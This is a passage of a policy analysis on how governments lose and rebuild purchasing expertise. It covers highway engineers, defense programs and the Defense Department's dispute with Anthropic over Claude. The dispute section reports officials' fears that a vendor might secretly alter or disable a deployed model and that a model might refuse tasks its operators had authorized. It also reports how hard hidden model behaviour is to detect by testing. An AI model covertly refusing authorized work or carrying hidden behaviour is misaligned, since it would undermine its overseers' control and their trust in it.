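Liscow and colleagues estimated that a project head one standard deviation higher in quality saves $749,000 a year, compared with average pay and benefits of $154,000. They concluded that the state should be willing to match private salaries, which they put at $210,000 to $380,000 for senior engineers. On typical projects, the saving looks much smaller, at roughly $157,000 a year, because 11 percent of the median project's cost is about $300,000 and a project head typically handles about one project every two years. Large projects probably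 account for much of the difference. The state pays for those too, so the higher figure may be right, but only if good engineers reduce the cost of large projects by a similar proportion.

### When engineers retire

The researchers also looked at years in which an unusual share of engineers retired from one of California's 12 highway districts. Many engineers leave soon after they qualify for a pension, so the timing depends partly on their age, which is unrelated to the difficulty of the next project.

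When an additional 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of projects awarded that year rose by 4.3 percent (4.5 percent in Liscow's interview with Statecraft), and the average project took about 12 days longer. The median cost rose by 2.3 percent, which was not statistically significant, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the effect.

An increase of 4.3 percent seems too large, because if every engineer had an equal share of the work, replacing 1 percent of them with people one standard deviation less capable would raise costs by only about 0.1 percent. The researchers explained the gap by assuming that the retiring engineers would have led the largest projects. In their simulation, costs rose by 6.2 percent under that assumption and by 2.8 percent if the retirees would have led projects chosen at random from the largest quarter. But many of the department's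 7,000 engineers do not lead projects, so the simulation may give the retirees too much influence. Some of the increase could also come from the heavier workload of those who stayed.

Assuming the 4.3 percent figure is accurate, the researchers calculated that if 1 percent of the department's engineers retired, the state would save $14.4 million in pay but spend an extra $80.2 million on projects. Liscow was still using this ratio of extra spending to savings, about six to one, in July 2026. The exact ratio is doubtful, but the state would still lose money if the extra spending were only a quarter as large.

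The studies of California retirements and federal employee deaths reach different conclusions about whether older employees matter most, perhaps because they measure different things. A state engineer with 30 years' experience knows which details a road plan needs, while the federal survey mostly captured whether people in an office worked well together.

### Does contracting save money anyway?

A government might accept some loss of expertise if contractors were much cheaper. Some projects clearly saved a lot of money, such as the Falcon 9 rocket and the guided bomb that Kelman praised, but the broader evidence is less consistent. The Reason Foundation, a research organization that favors privatization, reviewed cost comparisons of outsourced road and bridge work and found the range of results "disconcerting". It called these comparisons the only real body of research on what outsourcing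 infrastructure costs. It also found that governments often outsource for reasons other than cost.

A study of savings can easily leave out some of the costs. Suppose a state usually spends $1 million to design a road that costs $10 million to build, and a consultant offers to do the design for $800,000. If the consultant's plans are vague and bidders raise their prices by 3 percent, the state saves $200,000 on design but loses $300,000 on construction. A study of the design budget alone would show a 20 percent saving, even though the state spent $100,000 more overall.

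Outsourcing may not save highway departments money even on design. Some officials told Liscow and colleagues that a consultant inspector costs more than an equivalent employee. Departments often hire consultants, regardless of cost, because they have too few employees to do the work.

The evidence that competition saves money is stronger. In the highway data, each additional bidder was associated with costs about 8 percent lower, after controlling for the department's estimate. Claudia Allende and colleagues used a natural experiment in Chile and found a reduction of about 10 percent for each additional bidder on medicines. However, lower bids do not always mean a better result. Rodrigo Carril and colleagues found that advertising US defense contracts more widely brought in more bidders and lower winning bids, but also more delays and overruns.

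A capable buyer can get some of the benefits of competition without these problems. Spagnolo reviewed research on systems that record suppliers' past performance and use it in later competitions. Well-designed systems improved quality and workplace safety without raising prices, but badly designed ones could shut out small or new companies. This supports Kelman's case for using past performance, provided someone in government knows how to design the system.

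Spagnolo also compared two Swedish projects in which the government relied heavily on private partners. A very skilled public team managed the Arlanda Express, a rail link to Stockholm's main airport, and the project had no large delays or overruns. The purchase of the New Karolinska hospital in Solna, near Stockholm, was confused, with little public expertise and careless use of consultants who had their own agendas. But the hospital's cost data were poor, and its overrun did not seem unusually high for a project of its kind. A rail link is also very different from a hospital, so the comparison is only suggestive.

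### Does outsourcing cause the loss?

These studies show what happens when a government has better or worse buyers, but they do not show that outsourcing makes buyers worse. An agency loses knowledge when an engineer dies or retires, whether or not it uses contractors.

The highway evidence fits the opposite order, in which staff losses lead to outsourcing, at least as well. State highway employment fell by about 40,000 people, or 20 percent, between 1997 and 2020. Officials and contractors told Liscow and colleagues that departments used more consultants because good employees had retired or left. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) likewise cited staff shortages as a reason state transportation departments rely on consultants. Liscow also pointed out that public pay had not kept up with private pay.

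The highway data do not show whether hiring consultants then made the shortages worse. California would be a good place to test this, because its districts share the same pay scales. Researchers could check whether engineers in districts that outsourced more design work later led more expensive projects. The most direct test so far is Kirkpatrick and colleagues' study of English hospitals, which found no sign that consultants had replaced managers but did not measure the managers' skills.

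Some government agencies do invest in expertise. Decarolis and colleagues found that more competent federal offices tended to handle more complex contracts, which is consistent with agencies building up their staff where mistakes are most expensive. NASA scored near the top on their measure of competence but did not know enough about Starliner, so an office can be better than most at buying and still lack the expertise for an unusually hard purchase.

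There is even less evidence about how long a loss lasts. The California researchers compared retirements with the cost of projects awarded in the same year, so their results do not show whether districts recovered in later years. Decarolis and colleagues found that federal offices that performed badly on contracts tended to keep doing so. This makes a quick recovery seem less likely, but an office can stay weak for many reasons, including a bad long-serving manager.

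## Can a government take outsourced work back?

Few researchers have measured how long a government takes to recover lost expertise, so the best evidence comes from past attempts to rebuild it. In the 2000s the US Coast Guard, Britain's Ministry of Defence and the US Air Force took back responsibilities they had given to contractors. They changed their contracts and policies fairly quickly but took much longer to find people who could do the work.

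They took back the work of deciding what to build, approving designs and checking the results, but none of them started building its own ships, submarines or satellites. The work they took back is only part of what they had outsourced or might have outsourced, but it is the part a smart buyer needs most.

### What a return requires

Suppose a coast guard wants its own staff to maintain its patrol boats' radios, a job now done by the company that installed them. It needs technicians who can find faults, and they need the manuals and software, with the legal right to use and change them. They also need a workshop and test equipment, which the company may own. For perhaps a year the coast guard must pay both the company and its own technicians, because the boats still go to sea while the technicians learn. It also needs the company to let the technicians watch and ask questions.

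If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. Technicians cannot repair software they have no right to open, and manuals don't help an agency that employs nobody who understands them. The company's cooperation may be the hardest to get, because the company will lose the contract once the technicians have learned enough. It has more reason to help if it is losing money on the contract.

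### The Coast Guard's Deepwater program

The Coast Guard began its Deepwater program in the late 1990s to renew its ships, aircraft and communications equipment. It knew it had too few experienced staff to manage such a large purchase, so in June 2002 it hired a lead systems integrator, a contractor that defines, assembles and manages a program made up of many systems. The integrator was a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

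The Coast Guard specified what the fleet had to do, such as intercept illegal immigrants, and the joint venture chose the ships and aircraft. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008), officials had to buy the proposal as a package and could not reject any single item. The joint venture also led the teams that dealt with cost, schedule and performance problems, and the government's members of those teams acted as "customer" representatives.

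One project was to lengthen the Coast Guard's 110-foot patrol boats by 13 feet. The commandant permanently halted it in November 2006 because of safety and operational concerns. The Coast Guard had allocated about $95 million to these conversions, and another $39 million to the first design of a new patrol boat, which it also canceled.

The Coast Guard had some expertise that it could not use. During the design of the National Security Cutter, the largest of the new ships, Coast Guard engineers warned that the ship might not last as long as required. They recommended changes, but their role was only advisory and nobody acted on the recommendations. GAO thought the Coast Guard could have avoided some later costs if the designers had listened.

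In April 2007 the commandant acknowledged that the Coast Guard had relied too heavily on contractors and announced that it would become its own integrator. It put its own staff in charge of the project teams and made its project managers responsible for cost, schedule and performance. It also gave its technical offices the power to set standards and approve designs.

The Coast Guard borrowed much of the expertise it lacked. The first National Security Cutter had to meet 987 standards for its hull, machinery and electrical systems, and the joint venture was responsible for the paperwork on 892 of them. Starting with the third ship, the Coast Guard planned to have the American Bureau of Shipping, an independent body that sets standards for ships, review about 200 of the certifications. Navy inspectors ran the first ship's acceptance trials, and other Navy offices helped check communications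 security.

The program's official budget of $24.2 billion came from the joint venture's own forecast of contract costs. By mid-2009 the Coast Guard had made new estimates for some of the ships and aircraft, which were up to $2.7 billion, or about 39 percent, higher for those items. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009) attributed the changes in cost, schedule and capability partly to the Coast Guard's better understanding of what it was buying. Much of the increase was therefore probably a cost that the old budget had left out, rather than the cost of taking the work back.

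The Coast Guard also found a requirement it could relax. The joint venture had specified that a new patrol aircraft be available for missions more of the time than the Coast Guard's own standards required, which an official said would have needlessly raised operating costs. The Coast Guard could see this because it had never stopped flying patrols. Kelman had argued that a buyer mainly needs to know the government activity a contract supports, and here that knowledge was enough to identify the excessive requirement.

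It was not enough for the communications software. The cost of designing and developing the first version rose from $55.5 million to $141.3 million, partly because the Coast Guard could not see how the contractor was developing it. Lockheed Martin owned some of the code, so the Coast Guard depended on the contractor to maintain the software. In February 2009 the Coast Guard ordered a second version for up to $77.7 million and, as part of the deal, obtained some of the rights to the first version's code. It hoped to let other companies compete for later versions, but had not yet decided how to maintain the software at a reasonable cost.

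The Coast Guard also struggled to hire. Almost 20 percent of its acquisition posts were vacant in 2008, and 16 percent in April 2009, including posts for contracting officers and systems engineers. It asked for money to create 100 more posts, which it would also have to fill. Its military officers moved to new jobs every three years, so some would leave just after learning the work.

Meanwhile the Coast Guard hired more support contractors, and in 2008 they held every cost analyst post in its aviation program. The Coast Guard was still better off than before, because the analysts advised its managers but did not choose the aircraft. But if the managers could not judge the analysts' advice, they had much the same problem as when they could not judge a shipbuilder's.

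The Coast Guard had to keep buying while it learned. By May 2009, nine of its 13 Deepwater projects were behind schedule in meeting its own purchasing rules. It planned to have six of the eight large cutters built or under contract before it finished testing the first one in realistic operations in 2011. It still had about $2.3 billion of work under contract with the joint venture, and had agreed to give the venture no new work after January 2011. The handover would therefore last almost four years. After that, the Coast Guard would still buy the large cutters from Northrop Grumman, but directly.

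GAO's auditors judged that the Coast Guard had gained control and could expect better results. They could not yet tell whether the ships would be cheaper or better than they would have been under the joint venture.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain had a harder problem with its Astute submarines, because its contractors had lost expertise too. Until the 1990s the Ministry of Defence employed hundreds of engineers and designers to draw up the initial designs for its nuclear submarines, and kept about 50 people at the shipyard in Barrow to watch the construction. It then adopted a policy that officials called "eyes on, hands off", giving most of the design work to industry and cutting its staff at the yard to four.

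RAND, an American research organization, studied the program at the ministry's request and published its lessons in 2011. In March 1997 the ministry had signed a £2.4 billion contract with GEC Marconi to design the new class, build the first three submarines and support them in service. GEC Marconi had never designed a submarine. As the ministry shrank, many of its skilled people retired or changed careers, rather than moving to the private sector and continuing the work there as the ministry had assumed they would.

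GEC Marconi owned the Barrow yard, which had built most of Britain's nuclear submarines, but the yard had also lost much of its expertise. No one there had worked on the design of the previous class for almost 20 years. The workforce had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and the remaining designers were also busy with surface ships. Many suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped. The company kept its submarine design team near London, where it at first got little help from the yard's experienced designers.

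By August 2002 the program was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The ministry had not foreseen this because it had few people at the yard and nobody had a working system to track progress. RAND doubted that the ministry could have done much even if it had known, because it had given the contractor authority over the design and was reluctant to demand changes that it would have to pay for.

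In 2003 the ministry arranged help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, around a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest in the United States. They helped BAE Systems, which had taken over GEC Marconi's work, set up its design software and produce detailed drawings. They also taught the yard better ways to fit out sections of the hull. One of the Electric Boat staff eventually became BAE's director for the whole project.

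Electric Boat mostly restored the contractor's ability to design a submarine, but the ministry also had to rebuild its own ability to oversee the work. It increased its staff at Barrow to more than 30, cut about 13,000 technical requirements to roughly 3,000, and started taking part in decisions again. It took back formal authority over the design of the fourth and later submarines.

BAE had good reason to cooperate, because the original contract set a maximum price and made the company pay anything above it. Under a new agreement in December 2003, the ministry added about £430 million and BAE paid about £250 million. The price rose by another £580 million in 2007, because of inflation and because some assumptions about the Barrow yard's schedule were wrong.

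The Royal Navy commissioned the first submarine in August 2010, seven years after Electric Boat began helping. In 2009, Britain's National Audit Office had estimated that the contract would cost £1.35 billion (53 percent) more than the original price and that the first submarine would be 57 months late.

Lost expertise cannot explain all of this. As with SBIRS High, the starting price was too low. To reach it, the two sides had cut the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. They also expected only four of the submarine's 13 major systems to be new, but ten turned out to be new or heavily modified. A more expert ministry might have noticed this. But some officials wanted to sign before an election, in case a new government canceled the program.

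RAND relied on interviews and earlier reports and did not try to separate the effects of the American designers, the extra ministry staff and the extra money. Many interviewees said the yard was still not applying lessons from the first submarine to later ones.

Britain also failed to use some experts it still had. The Barrow yard had not tested a new nuclear submarine for about ten years, but workers at the Plymouth dockyard regularly refueled and repaired the existing ones. They worked for a different company, and BAE did not involve them in testing Astute. A few months after the launch in 2007, an oil pump failed and damaged two turbine generators. RAND thought involving the dockyard could have prevented some of the problems in testing.

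Maintenance was easier to take back. The original contract would have made the builder responsible for supporting the first submarines in service, but by 2003 the company was still unable or unwilling to offer a price. The ministry dropped the requirement and returned to its usual arrangement with the dockyards. The dockyards, now run by private companies, could take the work because they had never stopped maintaining submarines.

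### The Air Force tries to rebuild

The Air Force had a shortage across many programs. Young's panel criticized military space programs in 2003 and returned a year later to check on progress. In Jablonski's Air Force news story, *Report shows space programs improving*, Young called the panel's reaction "quite positive". Some corrections were effectively complete, but other areas still needed significant attention. He was most impressed that managers were again putting mission success ahead of cost, a change of culture he called "extraordinary".

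Less than a year later, Young told Congress that the government's systems engineering had shrunk to almost nothing. He could have been right both times, because engineers can start putting reliability first within months of a general's order, but a new engineer can't gain 15 years' experience that quickly.

GAO's interviews in 2005 support this reading. Officials said the Pentagon had too few experienced managers for its space programs and too few software experts. It was relying more on outside specialists, but they were also scarce. The contractors were short of technical staff too, so an agency that hired an expert might be taking one from the company building its satellite.

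In 2008 the secretary of the Air Force ordered a review of how the service bought all its equipment. *Independent Assessment* (Christle, Davis and Porter 2009) drew on interviews with 48 people and the work of a panel of retired generals and senior officials. It found that the acquisition workforce had fallen from a peak of nearly 52,000 to about 24,000, and that experienced people were still leaving rapidly. It said the decline had taken at least 15 years and "will not be fixed overnight". The panel's members had spent their careers in this work and might be expected to want more of it. The totals also do not show how many of the lost staff were engineers.

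The Air Force also made its own recovery harder. It had begun to rebuild its systems engineering in 2002, but in the mid-2000s it reorganized its main purchasing command into wings, groups and squadrons, like flying units. Before the change, senior engineers could move their staff between programs, so an engineer might test radar on one aircraft and then help design it for the next. Afterwards program managers controlled the engineers, and according to Jon Ogg, the command's former chief engineer, these moves stalled. Only one of the 48 people Christle and colleagues interviewed thought the new structure had worked.

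The Air Force reorganized the command again in 2012. But at the National Academies' 2015 workshop, several participants said that the official responsible for engineers' careers still had to negotiate with program executives to move an engineer. Ogg also said that engineers were having to relearn some practices by expensive trial and error, because the Pentagon had thrown out the military specifications that described them. The Pentagon had since brought back some of those specifications.

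Thirteen years after the Air Force began to rebuild, a few workshop participants thought that it often had too little technical information about its programs, and too few qualified people to understand the information it had, even with outside help. The workshop covered the whole Air Force, not just space, and nobody there measured how much its engineers knew. The slow recovery fits the model of expertise described earlier, but it could also mean that the Air Force never tried hard enough.

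### Are experts for hire enough?

| Program | What was missing | How long recovery took | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater | Control over designs and requirements, and enough staff | About two years to take over as integrator, with 16 percent of posts still vacant | $134 million for two canceled projects |
| Astute | Design skill at the ministry, the contractor and the yard | Seven years from the arrival of American help to the first submarine in service | £430 million added by the ministry in 2003, and a £580 million price increase in 2007 |
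| Air Force | Experienced managers and engineers | About a year to change priorities, but still short of qualified people after 13 years | No separate figure |

These costs partly reflect mistakes, inflation and unrealistic budgets, so they do not isolate the cost of taking work back. The times are not strictly comparable either, because the Coast Guard took over a management role while Britain had to finish a submarine.

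The Coast Guard and the Ministry of Defence did better than the Air Force partly because they could borrow experts. This might suggest that a government can safely outsource its core work as long as experts still exist somewhere and it can afford to hire them. Astute is the best evidence for this. Britain had lost much of its ability to design a nuclear submarine, and about 100 foreigners helped to restore it.

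But those people were available only because another government had kept them in practice. When the Cold War ended, Britain dropped its plans for an ambitious new submarine and put off designing the next class. The United States built the expensive Seawolf submarine and then another class. If the United States had also stopped for a decade, Britain might have had nobody to ask. Britain also needed a close ally willing to share such secret work, and it could not count on having one for everything it outsources.

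One program could make good use of the 100 people Electric Boat supplied, but the Air Force had lost about 28,000. Replacing even a tenth of them would have meant finding 2,800 people, 28 times as many. An agency that tries to hire that many will quickly run into the shortage that officials described to GAO.

Experts are also of little use without authority. The Coast Guard's engineers had doubts about the large cutter while it was still being designed, and the Plymouth dockyard had people who knew how to test submarines. Hiring more experts would not have solved either problem if nobody had to listen to them. Giving existing experts more authority is probably the cheapest part of taking work back, since the government already pays them, but they may need the supplier's data before they can use that authority. The Coast Guard had to get some of the rights to its own communications software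 from its supplier.

Taking work back therefore seems most likely to succeed when the government needs only a few experts, somebody else has kept them in practice, and the government can give them both data and authority. The Air Force's quick recovery in launching rockets and the transfer of the optical spy satellites to Lockheed Martin fit this pattern, since experienced people were still available for both. But these are only a handful of cases, all in defense and security, where experts are unusually scarce and governments unusually willing to pay. A city that wants to collect its own garbage again can probably buy the trucks and may find it much easier to hire people.

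A government can also keep a small group of its own people in practice so that it never has to start again. Christle and colleagues admired one such group at the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys the US Navy's aircraft. Its members lead or advise on every choice of supplier, so they get far more practice than an officer who makes such a choice once or twice in a career. The command had not lost a legal protest from a rejected bidder in more than 16 years, which shows that it followed the rules but not that it chose the best aircraft. Christle and colleagues wanted the Air Force to have a team of 15 to 25 experts at each of its purchasing centers. They also wanted its remaining senior experts to teach their colleagues and count the hours toward their own required training.

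## How dependent on AI have governments become?

A government can rely on AI to three degrees. An official deciding a disability claim might ask a chatbot to summarize the medical records and then decide the claim herself. A system might draft the decision for her to approve. Or an AI agent might gather the records, decide the claim and send the letter without her. The more of this work the software does, the harder it may be for the agency to manage without it.

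American agencies reported thousands of uses of AI for 2025, but the total does not show how many fall into each group. The Defense Department's experience is clearer evidence of dependence, because when it set out in 2026 to stop using one company's AI model, it needed more than seven months.

### What the federal inventory counts

Most US agencies must publish a yearly list of their uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines these lists in the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. It contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). But CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133, which would make the increase 69 percent. OMB may have raised the 2024 total after receiving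 late reports. Only 41 agencies contributed to the 2,133, so some of the growth may come from agencies that had not reported before.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of AI, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 367. Agencies had deployed a little over 1,800 systems, about half of those reported. Many of the others were probably still plans or trials.

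The total is a poor measure of dependence because it counts use cases, not people or decisions. A model that one laboratory runs twice a year and a system that screens every benefit claim would each count once. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in bulk, so a chatbot that thousands of officials use every day may add little to the total.

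The same guidance exempts the Defense Department, which may spend the most on AI. It requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, while civilian agencies committed a little over $3 billion in the latest budget cycle, according to FedScoop's *The government's AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*.

Agencies must label a use "high-impact" if it calls for extra safeguards, such as testing, independent review and a way for people to appeal. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register based on the agencies' reports, lists 445 high-impact uses, about 12 percent of the total. For each safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies left the entry blank. These agencies may still have the safeguard, so the blanks are better evidence of poor reporting than of missing protection.

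These totals don't show how many of the uses are agents. The State Department is moving toward agents, according to FedScoop. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that a Defense Department task force taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July 2026. But in September an official told Vincent that users could not yet build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, or connect it to an inbox. The official claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes at home, with a personal AI subscription, as in four hours on government systems. This is one person's account, but it suggests that some officials who wanted agents still had only a chatbot.

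Heavy use does not always mean dependence either. Another official refused to look at any work that the team had not run through AI at least once, partly so that they would learn to use it. The team could presumably have done the work without it.

### Fewer experts in government

American agencies adopted many of these systems while they were losing staff. NASA lost a fifth of its civil servants in 2025. The same year, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, closed 18F, a unit of technologists who built software for other agencies, helped them buy it, and could tell them whether a software company's price or schedule made sense.

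Jonathan Aberman argued in the FedScoop commentary that the staff cuts were pushing agencies toward AI, because their leaders had to show efficiency gains with fewer people. He offered no figures, and he runs a company that stands to gain if agencies worry about how their employees use AI. If he is right, agencies are turning to AI for the same reason state highway departments turned to consultants.

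Aberman also described a GAO review of how four agencies, including the Defense Department, had bought AI. Each agency was learning hard lessons on its own and not sharing them with the others. A central unit such as 18F can help, because its staff carry what they learn at one agency to the next. NASA Force may bring some technical people back into government, but they would work only at NASA.

### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

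Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that can answer questions, write software and act as an agent. American defense and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. By September 2025, Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*).

That fall Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both were contractual promises. Anthropic had no technical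 means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

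Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission if they needed an exception. He also warned that the company might secretly alter the model or disable it during an operation. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object.

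The dispute was partly over an incomplete contract. Neither side could foresee every military use of Claude, so they argued about who would decide the rest. "All lawful purposes" would have left those decisions to the department, while Anthropic's terms let the company decide two kinds of case.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the second implied that the government needed Claude even though the first treated it as too dangerous to keep using.

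Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Agencies that used them more heavily, like the Defense Department, were given six months. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One of the laws defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

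In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it publicly and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that her order permanently blocked that supply risk designation.

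The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the other way on the designation Hegseth had made under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought they made no legal difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical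 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The judges also differed on how well a buyer can check an AI model. Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers tested each version of Claude before using it, and that the government had not explained why these tests would miss a hidden bias. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model would still be unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both concerns are reasonable, because the department can test how a model behaves only in the situations its testers think of, and the model may behave differently in others.

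The department also seems to have misunderstood what it had bought. Michael's memo justifying the designation warned of possible "backdoors", or hidden ways for Anthropic to access a model already in use. The government later backed away from this claim. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model, and the model does not change on its own. Lin thought the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). A smart buyer would know whether its supplier could switch off the product. But if the real aim was to punish Anthropic, as Lin found, the department's engineers may have understood the technology and simply not been consulted.

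Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but neither ruling bars other agencies from using Claude.

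### Who could stop quickly

Many civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude. It also told employees to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it, which is useful for a buyer to know before it decides to leave a supplier.

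These agencies probably used Claude mostly to assist their staff. An official who loses access to a chatbot can switch to another one or write a summary herself. We know the agencies could stop using Claude, but the court's order does not show how much their work slowed down.

The Defense Department took much longer. On September 10, two weeks after the six-month deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models. On October 5 the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline.

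Accounts differ over when the most important system, Maven, stopped relying on Claude. The military uses Maven, which the software company Palantir runs, to organize intelligence. Michael said the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude ran inside Maven. Michael had a reason to make the move look nearly finished, and some of the BBC's sources were anonymous. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved most of Maven's functions but some users still had Claude.

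### Why removal was hard

Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting. The setup was more like a system whose output officials approve than like a chatbot. Some American allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so they may depend on its models without having chosen them.

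Palantir had built Claude into Maven, so canceling a contract with Anthropic would not have removed it. Goodwin and Salem (2026) pointed out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that Microsoft had also put Claude into its Copilot assistant and that Amazon offered it through its Bedrock service. So an agency could be using Claude without buying anything from Anthropic.

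A supplier that swaps one model for another has to adapt its software to the new model. Suppose Maven uses Claude to summarize a night of drone footage. Palantir's engineers may have spent months adjusting their instructions until Claude reported every vehicle in the right format. A rival model given the same instructions might leave out parked trucks or describe a bus as a truck. The engineers would have to find and correct these errors, and the department would then have to test the new model before approving it for classified work.

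Goodwin and Salem also pointed out that programmers use Claude to write software, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which code it wrote. A contractor ordered to remove every trace of Claude could not prove that it had done so. This matters less for dependence, because finished code keeps running after the programmer stops using Claude, whereas Maven's summaries would stop if nobody replaced the model.

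The delay had causes other than technical difficulty. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and commanders would have been reluctant to lose a system they were using in a war. Lin's order in March may also have reduced the pressure, although it did not stop the department from changing suppliers. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defense official, took the delay as a sign that AI models are not "plug and play", but the war and the lawsuits make it hard to say how much of the seven months was due to technical difficulty.

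The government was also unsure that it wanted to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defending computer systems, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, although NASA had ended at least some access to Anthropic's products only weeks earlier. By July the administration had softened the ban, according to Goodwin and Salem. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Defense Department announced that it had stopped using Claude.

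### Replacing a supplier without taking back the work

The department could leave Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to supply competing models, and it signed contracts with all three. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. It would have been hard for him to say the replacements were worse, and a former official told the BBC that the change had caused concern. But there is no public evidence that operations suffered.

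Michael drew a lesson Kettl would recognize, that whatever the merits of the dispute, the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, because any company might fall behind its rivals. With several suppliers, the department can credibly threaten to leave one, much as NASA could turn from Boeing to SpaceX.

Having rival suppliers helps a government only if they differ on the point in dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If they had all insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have had to accept them, try to compel a company to drop them, or do the work without the suppliers' models.

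The department did not try to return the work to people, so the case does not show whether it could have. Suppose software examines 10,000 images a night and picks out 200 for 20 analysts, who study ten each. The analysts can carry on much as before if the department replaces one company's model with another's. But if it gives up such models altogether, and each image still takes as long to study, it needs 1,000 analysts. It would have to find and train another 980, and might have to leave some images unseen.

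The department would have found this easier in 2026 than it might later. It had used Claude for only about two years, so most of its experienced analysts had learned their jobs without it.

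## Would AI agents hollow out the state further than contractors did?

A government that hires a contractor loses practice in the work, but the contractor's employees gain it, and the government can sometimes hire them when it needs help. If an AI agent does the work instead, there may be nobody to hire, so agents could hollow out the state further than contractors did. But a government can test an AI agent in ways it could never test a company's staff. Testing may make up for much of the lost practice when the work is routine and has clear answers. It helps much less with unusual work whose quality nobody can measure in advance.

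### The argument in steps

The case for expecting a deeper loss goes like this:

1. People learn to oversee a kind of work largely by doing it.
2. A government that delegates the work stops doing it, so its staff slowly lose the ability to oversee it.
3. If a contractor takes over, the contractor's staff keep the knowledge, and the government can hire them.
4. If agents replace the contractor's staff too, there may be no people left who know the work.
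5. The government can then neither do the work nor judge whether the agents do it well.

Goodwin and Salem come close to this argument when they describe AI as a second wave of privatization. The first wave replaced public employees with private ones, and the second replaces both with privately developed systems. They worry more about democratic accountability than about technical skill, but replacing employees with these systems would affect skill as well as accountability.

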